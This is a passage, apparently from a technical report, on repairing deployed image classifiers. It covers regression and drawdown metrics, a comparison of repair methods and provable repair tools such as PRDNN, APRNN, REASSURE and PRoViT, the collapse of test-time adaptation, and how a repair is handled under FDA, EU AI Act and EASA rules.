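Because a weight edit affects every later image, *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) calls for a repair that fixes both the reported cases and similar unreported ones, without changing the model's behaviour on anything else.

Researchers measure these aims on separate sets of images. Efficacy is the model's accuracy on the reported cases after the repair. Generalization is the gain in accuracy on similar images, and drawdown is the loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. If $N$ is the model before the repair, $N'$ the model after it and $D$ a set of ordinary images,

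$$\text{drawdown} = \text{accuracy}(N, D) - \text{accuracy}(N', D)$$

Drawdown can hide regressions because it is a net figure. If a repair turns 300 of 10,000 answers from right to wrong and happens to correct 290 others, the drawdown is only 0.1 percentage points despite 300 regressions. Regressions matter most when users have learned when to trust the old model, such as doctors who know its usual mistakes.

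The aims also conflict. A list of corrected answers, consulted before the model runs, would fix every reported image and change nothing else, but it would not help with the next similar image. A larger change to the weights may help with that image but cause errors on others.

### Sixteen repair methods on five models

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, December 2025) compared 16 repair methods under the same conditions. The five image classifiers ranged from LeNet5, a small network for handwritten digits, to DenseNet-121, which has 249 layers and was trained on ImageNet. The researchers used separate images to repair the models, choose the best version and test it. Some earlier studies had repaired models with images from the test set, which makes a method look better than it is.

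| What the method changes | Methods | Share of errors corrected | Share of all test images newly wrong | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model, through further training | 6 | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Selected layers | 2 | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |
| Selected neurons or weights | 8 | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |

The first two percentages have different bases, so a repair can correct many errors and still make the model worse. I-REPAIR retrains the weights that matter most for the failed images. On a CIFAR-10 network with 86.22% accuracy, for example, it corrected 19.6% of the errors but introduced new errors on 7.36% of all test images. Out of 10,000 images, that is about 270 corrections and 736 new errors.

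Targeting a small part of the network didn't reliably protect the rest. Averaged over all the models, the neuron-level methods caused almost as many regressions as further training but corrected only half as many errors. GenMuNN, the most conservative of them, caused almost no regressions but corrected no errors on four of the five models. In just 11 of the study's 63 cases, a method corrected more than 5% of a model's errors without lowering its accuracy.

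Repairs also worked less well on larger models. Apricot, which trains extra networks to determine how to adjust the weights, corrected over 70% of LeNet5's errors but under 3% of a ResNet-18's, and it lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy by more than 10%. CARE, which removed backdoors from small networks in minutes, ran for 65 hours on DenseNet-121 and left its accuracy unchanged.

A repair can raise a model's accuracy while making it less robust or less fair. HUDD groups the heat maps of failed images to find common causes, then retrains the model on images that resemble each group. It had some of the best gains in accuracy, but every model it repaired became easier to fool with adversarial perturbations. On a face classifier, the layer-level method 3M-DNN increased a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by 44%, while the neuron-level method INNER reduced it by 34%.

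You and colleagues could reduce some of these side effects by running the original and repaired models together and combining their outputs. This takes twice the computation and doesn't explain why the repair caused the side effects.

The results may understate how well repairs work on the defects in earlier sections. The study covered a model's ordinary errors, which can have hundreds of unrelated causes, and left out methods for removing backdoors. A trigger or a source tag is a single cause, so a repair has a better chance of carrying over to other images. But regressions are still a concern for either kind of repair, because they occur on images unrelated to the fault.

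### The price of avoiding every regression

Customers used to ordinary software may expect a fix to break nothing. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto et al., 2025) describes an attempt to meet that expectation at Fujitsu. The network sorted pictures of cars into seven classes, and 10,186 pictures were available for training, repair and testing. The researchers wanted to improve its answers on partly hidden cars in one experiment and on front and rear views in two others. In one of those two, front and rear views were rare in training and became common later.

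Their method picks out weights that affect the failed images but not the correct ones, and uses particle swarm optimization, as CARE does, to search for better values. The search rewards each image that is corrected or stays correct. The researchers ran each of 66 combinations of settings ten times.

Some settings caused no regressions for front and rear views, with and without the change in the data, but no such setting was found for partly hidden cars. Even the settings without regressions fixed few errors. When no regressions were allowed in either the training or the test images, the repair typically corrected at most one image, and some of the repaired networks were almost identical to the original. Giving more weight to images that should stay correct reduced both the regressions and the corrections.

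Repairs caused more regressions when the team checked each candidate against 1,000 correct images instead of 500. The score included the share of these images that stayed correct, multiplied by 6 in this test. Each regression therefore lowered the score by 6/500 = 0.012 with the smaller sample and by 0.006 with the larger one, while the reward for correcting an image stayed the same. Engineers who enlarge the sample should also raise the multiplier.

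### A repair as a linear program

Some methods can prove that a repair works on the reported cases. Such a repair is hard to find because changing a weight in a ReLU network changes the values passed to later neurons and can also switch those neurons on or off, which changes the formula for the output. Finding weights that satisfy a list of requirements is NP-hard even if only one layer may change, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

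PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, separates the two effects by using two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the original weights and only determines which neurons are on. The second computes the output, using the on-off pattern from the first. If engineers change one layer of the second copy, no neuron switches on or off, and the output changes linearly with that layer's weights.

The repair then becomes a linear program, a search for the smallest change that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Standard software solves such problems quickly. In the researchers' example, a network with a single input outputs −0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and −1 at $x = 1.5$. The repaired network should output between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Let $\Delta_2$, $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$ be the changes to three weights. They move the first output by $-0.5\Delta_2$ and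 the second by $1.5(\Delta_3 - \Delta_2) + \Delta_4$. The first output has to fall by 0.3 to 0.5 and the second has to rise by 0.8 to 1, so the conditions are

$$0.3 \le 0.5\Delta_2 \le 0.5$$

$$0.8 \le 1.5(\Delta_3 - \Delta_2) + \Delta_4 \le 1$$

The smallest total change that satisfies both is $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, $\Delta_3 \approx 1.13$ and $\Delta_4 = 0$. The outputs become −0.8 and −0.2. For a classifier, the correct class must have a higher logit than every other class, and these conditions are also linear inequalities.

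PRDNN either finds the smallest such change to the chosen layer or proves that this layer has none. The researchers tested it on SqueezeNet, a network with about 728,000 weights, reduced to nine classes. The network correctly classified 18.6% of 752 photographs from an existing dataset of images that such networks often misclassify. After eight and a half minutes of repair with PRDNN, it classified all 752 correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning the whole network until it got them all right took between one and three hours and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 13 to 15 points. The PRDNN figures are for the layer that turned out best, and repairing earlier layers often reduced accuracy much more.

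### From single images to regions

Engineers may want a guarantee for every amount of fog on a picture, not only for one foggy copy. The pictures between a clean image and its foggy copy form a line of infinitely many points. A ReLU network divides this line into pieces and follows a single linear formula on each. If both ends of a piece satisfy a linear condition, so does every point between them. PRDNN only needs to check the ends because it never changes where the pieces begin and end.

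One hundred such lines between clean and foggy handwritten digits gave 16,024 points to check. Repairing the second layer took 11 minutes and guaranteed the right answer everywhere on all 100 lines. It also raised accuracy on 10,000 other foggy digits from 19.5% to 62.4%, with a drawdown of 2.4 points. In its best configuration, fine-tuning raised accuracy on those other digits by 60 points, with a drawdown of 3.2 points, and took under two seconds. But with different settings it lost 31 points on clean digits, and it could never guarantee the right answer along a whole line.

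PRDNN doubles the size of the network and in practice can handle only lines and flat two-dimensional regions. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid both problems with APRNN. APRNN edits the original network directly, so the pieces can move, and correcting the corners of a region may no longer be enough. In one example, the output should stay between 0 and 0.4 for all inputs from 1.5 to 3. After the two ends are repaired, the output is 0.35 at 1.5 and 0.4 at 3, but 0.532 at 2.

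APRNN avoids this by first adjusting the weights until the network follows one linear formula on the whole region. Extra inequalities keep each neuron either on at every corner or off at every corner. A second linear program then corrects the corners, which also corrects every point between them. The repaired network is no larger than the original, and the method works on big networks such as ResNet-152. However, it may fail to find a repair even when one exists.

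The time grows with the number of corners, which limits the regions engineers can describe. If ten pixels can each vary independently between two values, the region has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ corners. With 100 pixels, it has more than $10^{30}$.

REASSURE, introduced in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021), adds a small patch network and leaves the original weights unchanged. The patch corrects the output throughout the linear region around the faulty image, which is the set of inputs for which the same neurons are on. Outside the region, the correction fades to zero at a rate that engineers set with a parameter $\gamma$. Suppose a network has one input and the patch subtracts 0.5 from the output for all inputs between 1 and 2. With $\gamma = 10$, it still subtracts 0.25 at 2.05 and nothing from 2.1 onwards.

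If $\gamma$ is large enough, REASSURE guarantees that regions that don't touch the repaired one keep exactly the same output, and that neighbouring regions that met the requirements still meet them. It also always finds a patch. On a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, it repaired 20 faulty regions and left accuracy at about 98%. PRDNN repaired the same regions but reduced accuracy to 83%, and 8% of the regions that had been correct in a mirror-image situation became incorrect.

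Such a local patch does little for similar images. Fu and Li repaired a digit classifier using errors from its own test set. Correcting 100 errors raised accuracy on that set from 98.0% to 99.0%. The set has 10,000 images, so the 100 repaired images account for almost all of the gain.

For large networks, the patch has to start at a later layer, or it would need far too many weights. The locality guarantee then applies to that layer's features, which may be similar even for two pictures that look quite different. In the 2025 comparison, REASSURE patched the final layers of LeNet5 and caused regressions on 0.14% of the test images.

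Nawas, Tao and Thakur had more success with generalization in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*. Their method, PRoViT, edits only the last layer's weights for classes that occur among the faulty images. They repaired ViT-L/32 on 10,000 pictures made by adding fog, frost, snow or excess brightness to 100 photographs. The linear program took 52 minutes, and the repaired model classified all the pictures correctly. Accuracy rose by 31.7 points on similar pictures made from other photographs and fell by 0.02 points on ordinary ones. Fine-tuning all the layers on 2,000 pictures destroyed nearly all of the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

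The same procedure lowered ResNet-152's accuracy on ordinary images by 11.3 points, even though there were only 2,000 pictures to repair. Nawas and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for the difference, so engineers can't assume a new kind of network will behave like a transformer.

| Method | Inputs with a guarantee | Can it fail to find a repair? | Added size | Example of time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
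| PRDNN | Listed images, or lines and flat regions | Yes, but it then proves that the chosen layer has none | Doubles the network | 8.5 minutes for 752 photographs |
| APRNN | Listed images, or regions with listed corners | Yes | None | Grows with the number of corners |
| REASSURE | The linear region around each listed image | No | One patch per region | 2.5 seconds for 87 regions in a small network |
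| PRoViT | Listed images | Yes | None | 52 minutes for 10,000 pictures |

### Outside the guaranteed region

The single-input example shows that a proven repair can change the network's answer on other inputs. Suppose a positive output means "stop sign" and a negative one means "no stop sign". The original network outputs −1 for every input between 1 and 2. The repaired network outputs $0.533x - 1$ on this interval, which gives the required −0.2 at 1.5. But at 2 it outputs about 0.07, so the answer changes to "stop sign". This is a regression, even though the repair meets both conditions and makes the smallest possible change to the weights.

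The repair also makes the output jump at $x = 1$, from −1.6 just below it to −0.47 just above, where the original network had no jump. This happens because PRDNN changes the formulas on the two sides of the border separately. Two almost identical images on either side of such a border could therefore now get different answers.

Engineers could add a condition for $x = 2$, but they would also have to think of every other input that matters, which is not feasible for photographs. One repair guaranteed correct outputs for 100 digits under any amount of fog, but the repaired model still misclassified more than a third of the other foggy digits. The guarantee also does not cover rain.

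A proof is also useful only if the requirements are right. *PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses patches like those of REASSURE to deliberately make a model give wrong answers for images it is supposed to forget. The mathematics works equally well for a mistaken label, so if an engineer misreads a blurred sign and enters the wrong class, the repair will guarantee the wrong answer.

### How many clean tests are enough?

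Outside the guaranteed region, engineers have to rely on tests. Suppose a repair spoils a share $r$ of the images that the old model got right. If engineers test $n$ such images, chosen at random, the chance of seeing no regression is $(1-r)^n$. They can rule out any $r$ for which this chance is below 5%, so the largest rate still possible at 95% confidence is

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

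With no regressions in 3,000 images, $r$ is at most about 0.1%. At that rate, a system that gets a million images right every day could still get up to about 1,000 of them wrong after the repair. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 images without a regression. One regression in 3,000 images would raise the bound to 0.16%.

The bound applies to the average regression rate over all images. If only 30 of the 3,000 images show night scenes, the bound for night scenes alone is about 10%. A repair that spoils one night image in 50 would have a 55% chance of causing no regression among these 30.

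Engineers also need separate images for choosing a repair and testing it. Suppose they try 66 candidates that each cause regressions on 0.1% of images. Each has a 5% chance of showing no regressions on 3,000 test images. If the candidates pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{66}$, or 97%. Nakagawa and colleagues searched through 66 settings by hand and highlighted those with the fewest regressions on the test images, so the low counts are weak evidence about new images. They say that preventing regressions on unknown data is inherently difficult.

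Engineers can check for regressions without labelling every image. A regression can occur only on images where the old and new models give different answers, so engineers can run both models on a large number of unlabelled images from the system's own camera and ask people to label only the images where the answers differ. If the models disagree on 40 of 30,000 images, only those 40 need labels. This doesn't reveal errors that both models make, but those aren't regressions.

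### One repair after another

A system in service for years may need many repairs, and small losses add up. If each of 50 repairs spoils 0.1% of the answers that were still right, and nothing restores them, the model loses almost 5% of its original correct answers, even though each repair would pass a test that allows a 0.1% loss. Engineers should therefore compare each new version with the original model as well as with the previous one.

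A later repair can also undo an earlier one. Two rank-one edits to the same layer interfere if their keys overlap, because the second edit shifts the output that the first one had set. Fu and Li warn that this can lead to a circle of repairs, each of which brings back an old fault. One way to avoid this is to solve for the old and new cases together, but each added case leaves less freedom in choosing the repair. When Fu and Li used PRDNN to correct an AlexNet on 10 photographs, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.1%. With 50 photographs, it fell to 68.9%.

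REASSURE comes with a proof that a new patch does not make a previously repaired region incorrect. Where two regions touch, the method applies the first correction to both regions and adds only the difference between the two corrections in the second, because adding both corrections would change the shared border twice.

Each repair makes the network larger. In the collision-avoidance network, which originally had about 3,000 weights, each patch added 66 on average. After 1,000 repairs, the patches would be 22 times as large as the original network. In AlexNet, which had about 60 million weights, a repair added 500,000 on average, so 120 such repairs would double its size.

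### Models that update themselves

Test-time adaptation continually updates a model's weights while it is in service, without an engineer, using incoming images that have no labels. It is meant to follow gradual changes, such as a lens getting dirty or the onset of winter, without waiting for anyone to collect data.

Without labels, the update needs some other target. A common choice is to make predictions more certain by lowering their entropy,

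$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

which is zero when one class has a probability of 1. This helps if the model's leading guess is usually right. But entropy is also zero for a model that calls every image a car with complete certainty, and the update may drift towards that answer. This is known as collapse.

A small calculation shows how it can start. Suppose a model outputs one logit, which is positive for "car" and negative for "horse". Three cars have a logit of 2 and two horses a logit of −1, so all five answers are right. The update may change only a constant $b$ that the model adds to every logit. At $b = 0$, the derivative of the average entropy with respect to $b$ is about −0.047. Raising $b$ therefore lowers the entropy, because the cars affect the average more than the horses do, and this remains true as $b$ grows.

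| | $b = 0$ | $b = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of the cars and the horses | 2 and −1 | 5 and 2 |
| Average entropy | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Average confidence | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Right answers | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

By the time $b$ reaches 3, the model calls both horses cars. Real networks have many more weights that can change, and a more balanced mix of images might have prevented this drift. But a camera often sees the same kind of object for a long time, so unbalanced batches are normal in deployment.

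The confidence baseline is useless as an alarm here because the update directly raises the model's confidence. In the example, confidence would rise steadily while the model lost its ability to recognize horses. Every update can also change the attribution maps of ordinary images, so a normal range that engineers measured on the original model gradually stops applying.

A frozen copy of the original model is a better reference. If the adapted model starts to disagree with it much more often, either the adaptation is correcting errors or the model is collapsing, and a few labelled images can show which. Counting how often the model predicts each class also helps, since a collapsing model predicts fewer and fewer classes. However, a real change in the incoming images can look the same.

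Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a healthy model has a 5% chance of failing each daily check, and the checks are independent, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Engineers can instead use confidence sequences, which are bounds on the error rate that hold simultaneously at all times, no matter how often anyone checks. These bounds are wider than those for a single test. They still require labels or a trustworthy substitute, and an adapting model's own confidence does not qualify.

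## Changing a model that is already in service

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system has to stay safe until engineers have found the fault, repaired it and tested the repair. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that most research on monitors does not cover what happens after the alarm.

Suppose several clinics use a model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Like the model that Yang and colleagues repaired, it has learned to treat coloured patches as a sign of a benign lesion. The clinics take 400 photographs a day, 40 of them with a patch, and 2% of all the lesions are malignant. These figures are invented, and so are the other figures for the clinics below. A sensible division of decisions might be:

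| Step | Who decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold an answer | Software, using a rule that the manufacturer and the clinics agreed in advance | One alarm |
| Confirm the defect | The manufacturer's engineers and a dermatologist | Answers that change when they cover or add a patch |
| Apply a temporary hot-fix | The manufacturer's safety officer | Tests showing that it is safer than the alternatives |
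| Accept a weight edit for trial | A reviewer who did not make the edit | Results on unseen images, judged by criteria set beforehand |
| Start the release | The manufacturer and each clinic | A parallel run, with dermatologists reviewing the disagreements |
| Roll back | The engineer on duty | A breach of a limit set beforehand |

### Abstaining and falling back

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a controller that combines the model's output with the monitor's verdict to produce a "safe output". Which output is safe depends on the system. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the most common response is to switch to a simpler control program that does not use the faulty model. But simple programs often can't interpret camera images, so self-driving systems usually hand control to a person or brake hard. A driver may not react in time,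 and an emergency stop on a motorway is dangerous.

A skin clinic has more time, so the model can abstain and leave the photograph to a dermatologist. If the monitor flags 36 of the 40 photographs with patches and 5% of the other 360, dermatologists have 54 extra photographs to read every day, which takes nearly two hours at two minutes each.

The clinics could reduce this work by weighing the cost of a review against the cost of a mistake. If $p$ is the probability that a lesion is malignant, $C$ the cost of missing a malignant lesion and $c$ the cost of a review, the model should answer "benign" only if

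$$p\,C < c$$

If a missed cancer is 500 times as bad as a review, $p$ must be below 0.2% for a "benign" answer to be accepted. However, this rule fails for this defect, because the patch lowers the model's estimate of $p$. A lesion that the model would rate at 5% without the patch might get 0.1% with it, and the rule would accept the answer. The clinics therefore need a separate rule that withholds every "benign" answer when a patch is present. A "malignant" answer can stand, because a doctor will examine the lesion anyway.

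Kaakai and Raffi argue that one wrong prediction rarely causes a disaster in a well-designed industrial system, because no component can cause one alone. They worry more about a model that keeps failing. This is a reason to withhold one answer after one alarm, and to stop using the model on a whole group of images after many alarms. But their assumption holds in the clinics only if a doctor also looks at the lesions that the model classifies as benign. Otherwise a single error could delay a cancer patient's treatment.

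### Confirming the defect and bridging the gap

Engineers can confirm the defect by comparing the effect of covering the patches with that of covering ordinary skin. They should also add patches to photographs of lesions confirmed as malignant by biopsy, which Yang and colleagues' test did not include. If a coloured patch changes 30 of 100 "malignant" answers to "benign", and a skin-coloured one changes only one, the defect is dangerous.

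A hot-fix could then repaint the patches before the model processes the image. Ferreira and colleagues list similar image repairs for fog, water drops and damaged pixels. But a hot-fix replaces a dermatologist's reading with an answer nobody has checked, so it makes sense mainly if the dermatologists can't keep up with the extra work. It should also have an end date, or it may become permanent without the tests a permanent change needs.

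Meanwhile, engineers prepare a weight edit and test it offline. Yang and colleagues' repair made the model less accurate on benign lesions with patches, so the reviewer must decide beforehand how many more false alarms to accept in exchange for fewer missed cancers. The test images should include malignant lesions with and without patches, on different skin tones and from different cameras.

### Running in parallel, then releasing in stages

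If the edited model passes, it can process the clinics' photographs alongside the old one, while doctors see only the old model's answers and the patch rule stays in force. This reveals problems that stored test images may miss, such as those caused by a new camera. In 30 days, both models would process 12,000 photographs, about 240 of them showing malignant lesions. Even if the old model recognised all 240 and the new one missed none, the clinics could conclude with 95% confidence only that the new model misses no more than about 1.2% of the malignant lesions the old one recognises. They would also have to wait for biopsy results, and lesions that both models call benign may never get a biopsy. Because doctors don't see the new model's answers, the parallel run also wouldn't show how they respond to them.

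The manufacturer could next release the model to one small clinic. If that clinic takes 20 photographs a day, a two-week stage covers 280 photographs and only five or six malignant lesions. That sample is large enough to reveal crashes or a surge in referrals, but too small to reveal a slight drop in cancer detection. Evidence about missed cancers therefore has to come mainly from the offline test and from later stages with more patients.

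Engineers also need to watch any system that uses the model's output. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from a hospital. One system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. An update that makes the first system more accurate could make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second.

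To roll back, engineers need the old model's weights and decision thresholds, and the monitor's normal range for that model. They should run the old model with the patch rule, since the old model alone would bring back the defect. The engineer on duty can roll back without waiting for approval if that combination has already passed its tests.

A rollback doesn't correct past answers. Whether or not the repair succeeds, the clinics should search their records for lesions with patches that the model called benign, and ask a dermatologist to review them. The clinics can do this only if they have stored the photographs and recorded which version of the model gave each answer.

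### US medical devices

In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan when they apply to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

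The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely effects. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers don't have to use a plan.

An FDA webinar from January 2025, *Final Guidance*, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The plan for changing the system allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for greater speed, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and just as accurate needs no new submission, but a version for a different dose of the imaging drug needs one because the plan doesn't cover that change.

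Plans can include changes that software makes automatically. In the 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA agreed to consider such changes and suggested that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for them. It also recommended:

- including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test
- comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version
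- keeping test images separate from those used for development
- leaving out any change that fails its acceptance criteria, unless the cause of the failure lies outside the plan.

The guidance does not name hot-fixes or weight edits, so applying it to them requires interpretation. If the detector and the correction were already part of the authorised device, running them probably counts as ordinary operation and needs no further permission. Adding them later changes the device, so the manufacturer would have to check whether its plan covers the change or a new submission is needed.

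The plan would probably have to cover any automatic weight edit. It could include edits that reduce the model's reliance on patches and ink marks, and specify fixed test images and a minimum sensitivity. A plan to repair any defect that the monitor finds would probably be too vague. After an alarm, the software would also have to test each edit before installing it. The plan would need a safeguard against edits that pass the tests by luck after many attempts.

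Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to research covering 2023 to 2025 that Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets them. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

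The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in service. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Later changes are therefore judged against the initial assessment, and Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define it.

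On this reading, an automatic hot-fix that the provider documented and tested in the initial assessment would be allowed. The provider would have to describe an automatic weight edit in advance, including its expected effect on performance. An unplanned repair would need a new assessment if it affected compliance or changed the intended purpose. This too is interpretation, and it is particularly unclear whether a repair that only makes the system more accurate "affects" compliance. The European Commission's planned guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation in June 2026, may settle this.

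If a hospital's own engineers substantially modify a high-risk system, the hospital may become its provider and take on the provider's obligations. In the skin-lesion example, the clinics should therefore report the defect and withhold the affected answers, but leave the weight edit to the manufacturer.

The Act also requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its life. A provider that has reason to think a system no longer complies must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate. These duties could oblige the manufacturer to act on the patches, but they do not require an automatic repair. The Commission plans a voluntary template for monitoring, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

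None of these rules for high-risk systems apply yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and education
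- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The later date would probably apply to the skin-lesion classifier because it is a medical device. Until then, the EU's medical device rules still apply and can require outside approval for changes that affect safety or performance. A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start to apply generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A large repair could therefore bring an old classifier under the Act.

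Technical standards could help providers show that a repaired system complies, but they are late. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter about learning during operation. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, so a manufacturer could not use the paper to justify automatically editing a model's weights in flight.

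Engineers could still edit a copy of the model on the ground and seek approval for the edit as a design change. The amount of new assessment needed would depend on the change and its effect on safety.

A hot-fix might fit more easily, although this is again interpretation. If its detector, correction and thresholds are all frozen, the system does not learn in flight, even though it treats some images differently. The manufacturer would have to include the hot-fix in the original safety case and show what happens when the detector is wrong. For a system that finds the runway during landing, rejecting the image may be easier to justify than correcting it. The pilots would then land by other means or abandon the approach.
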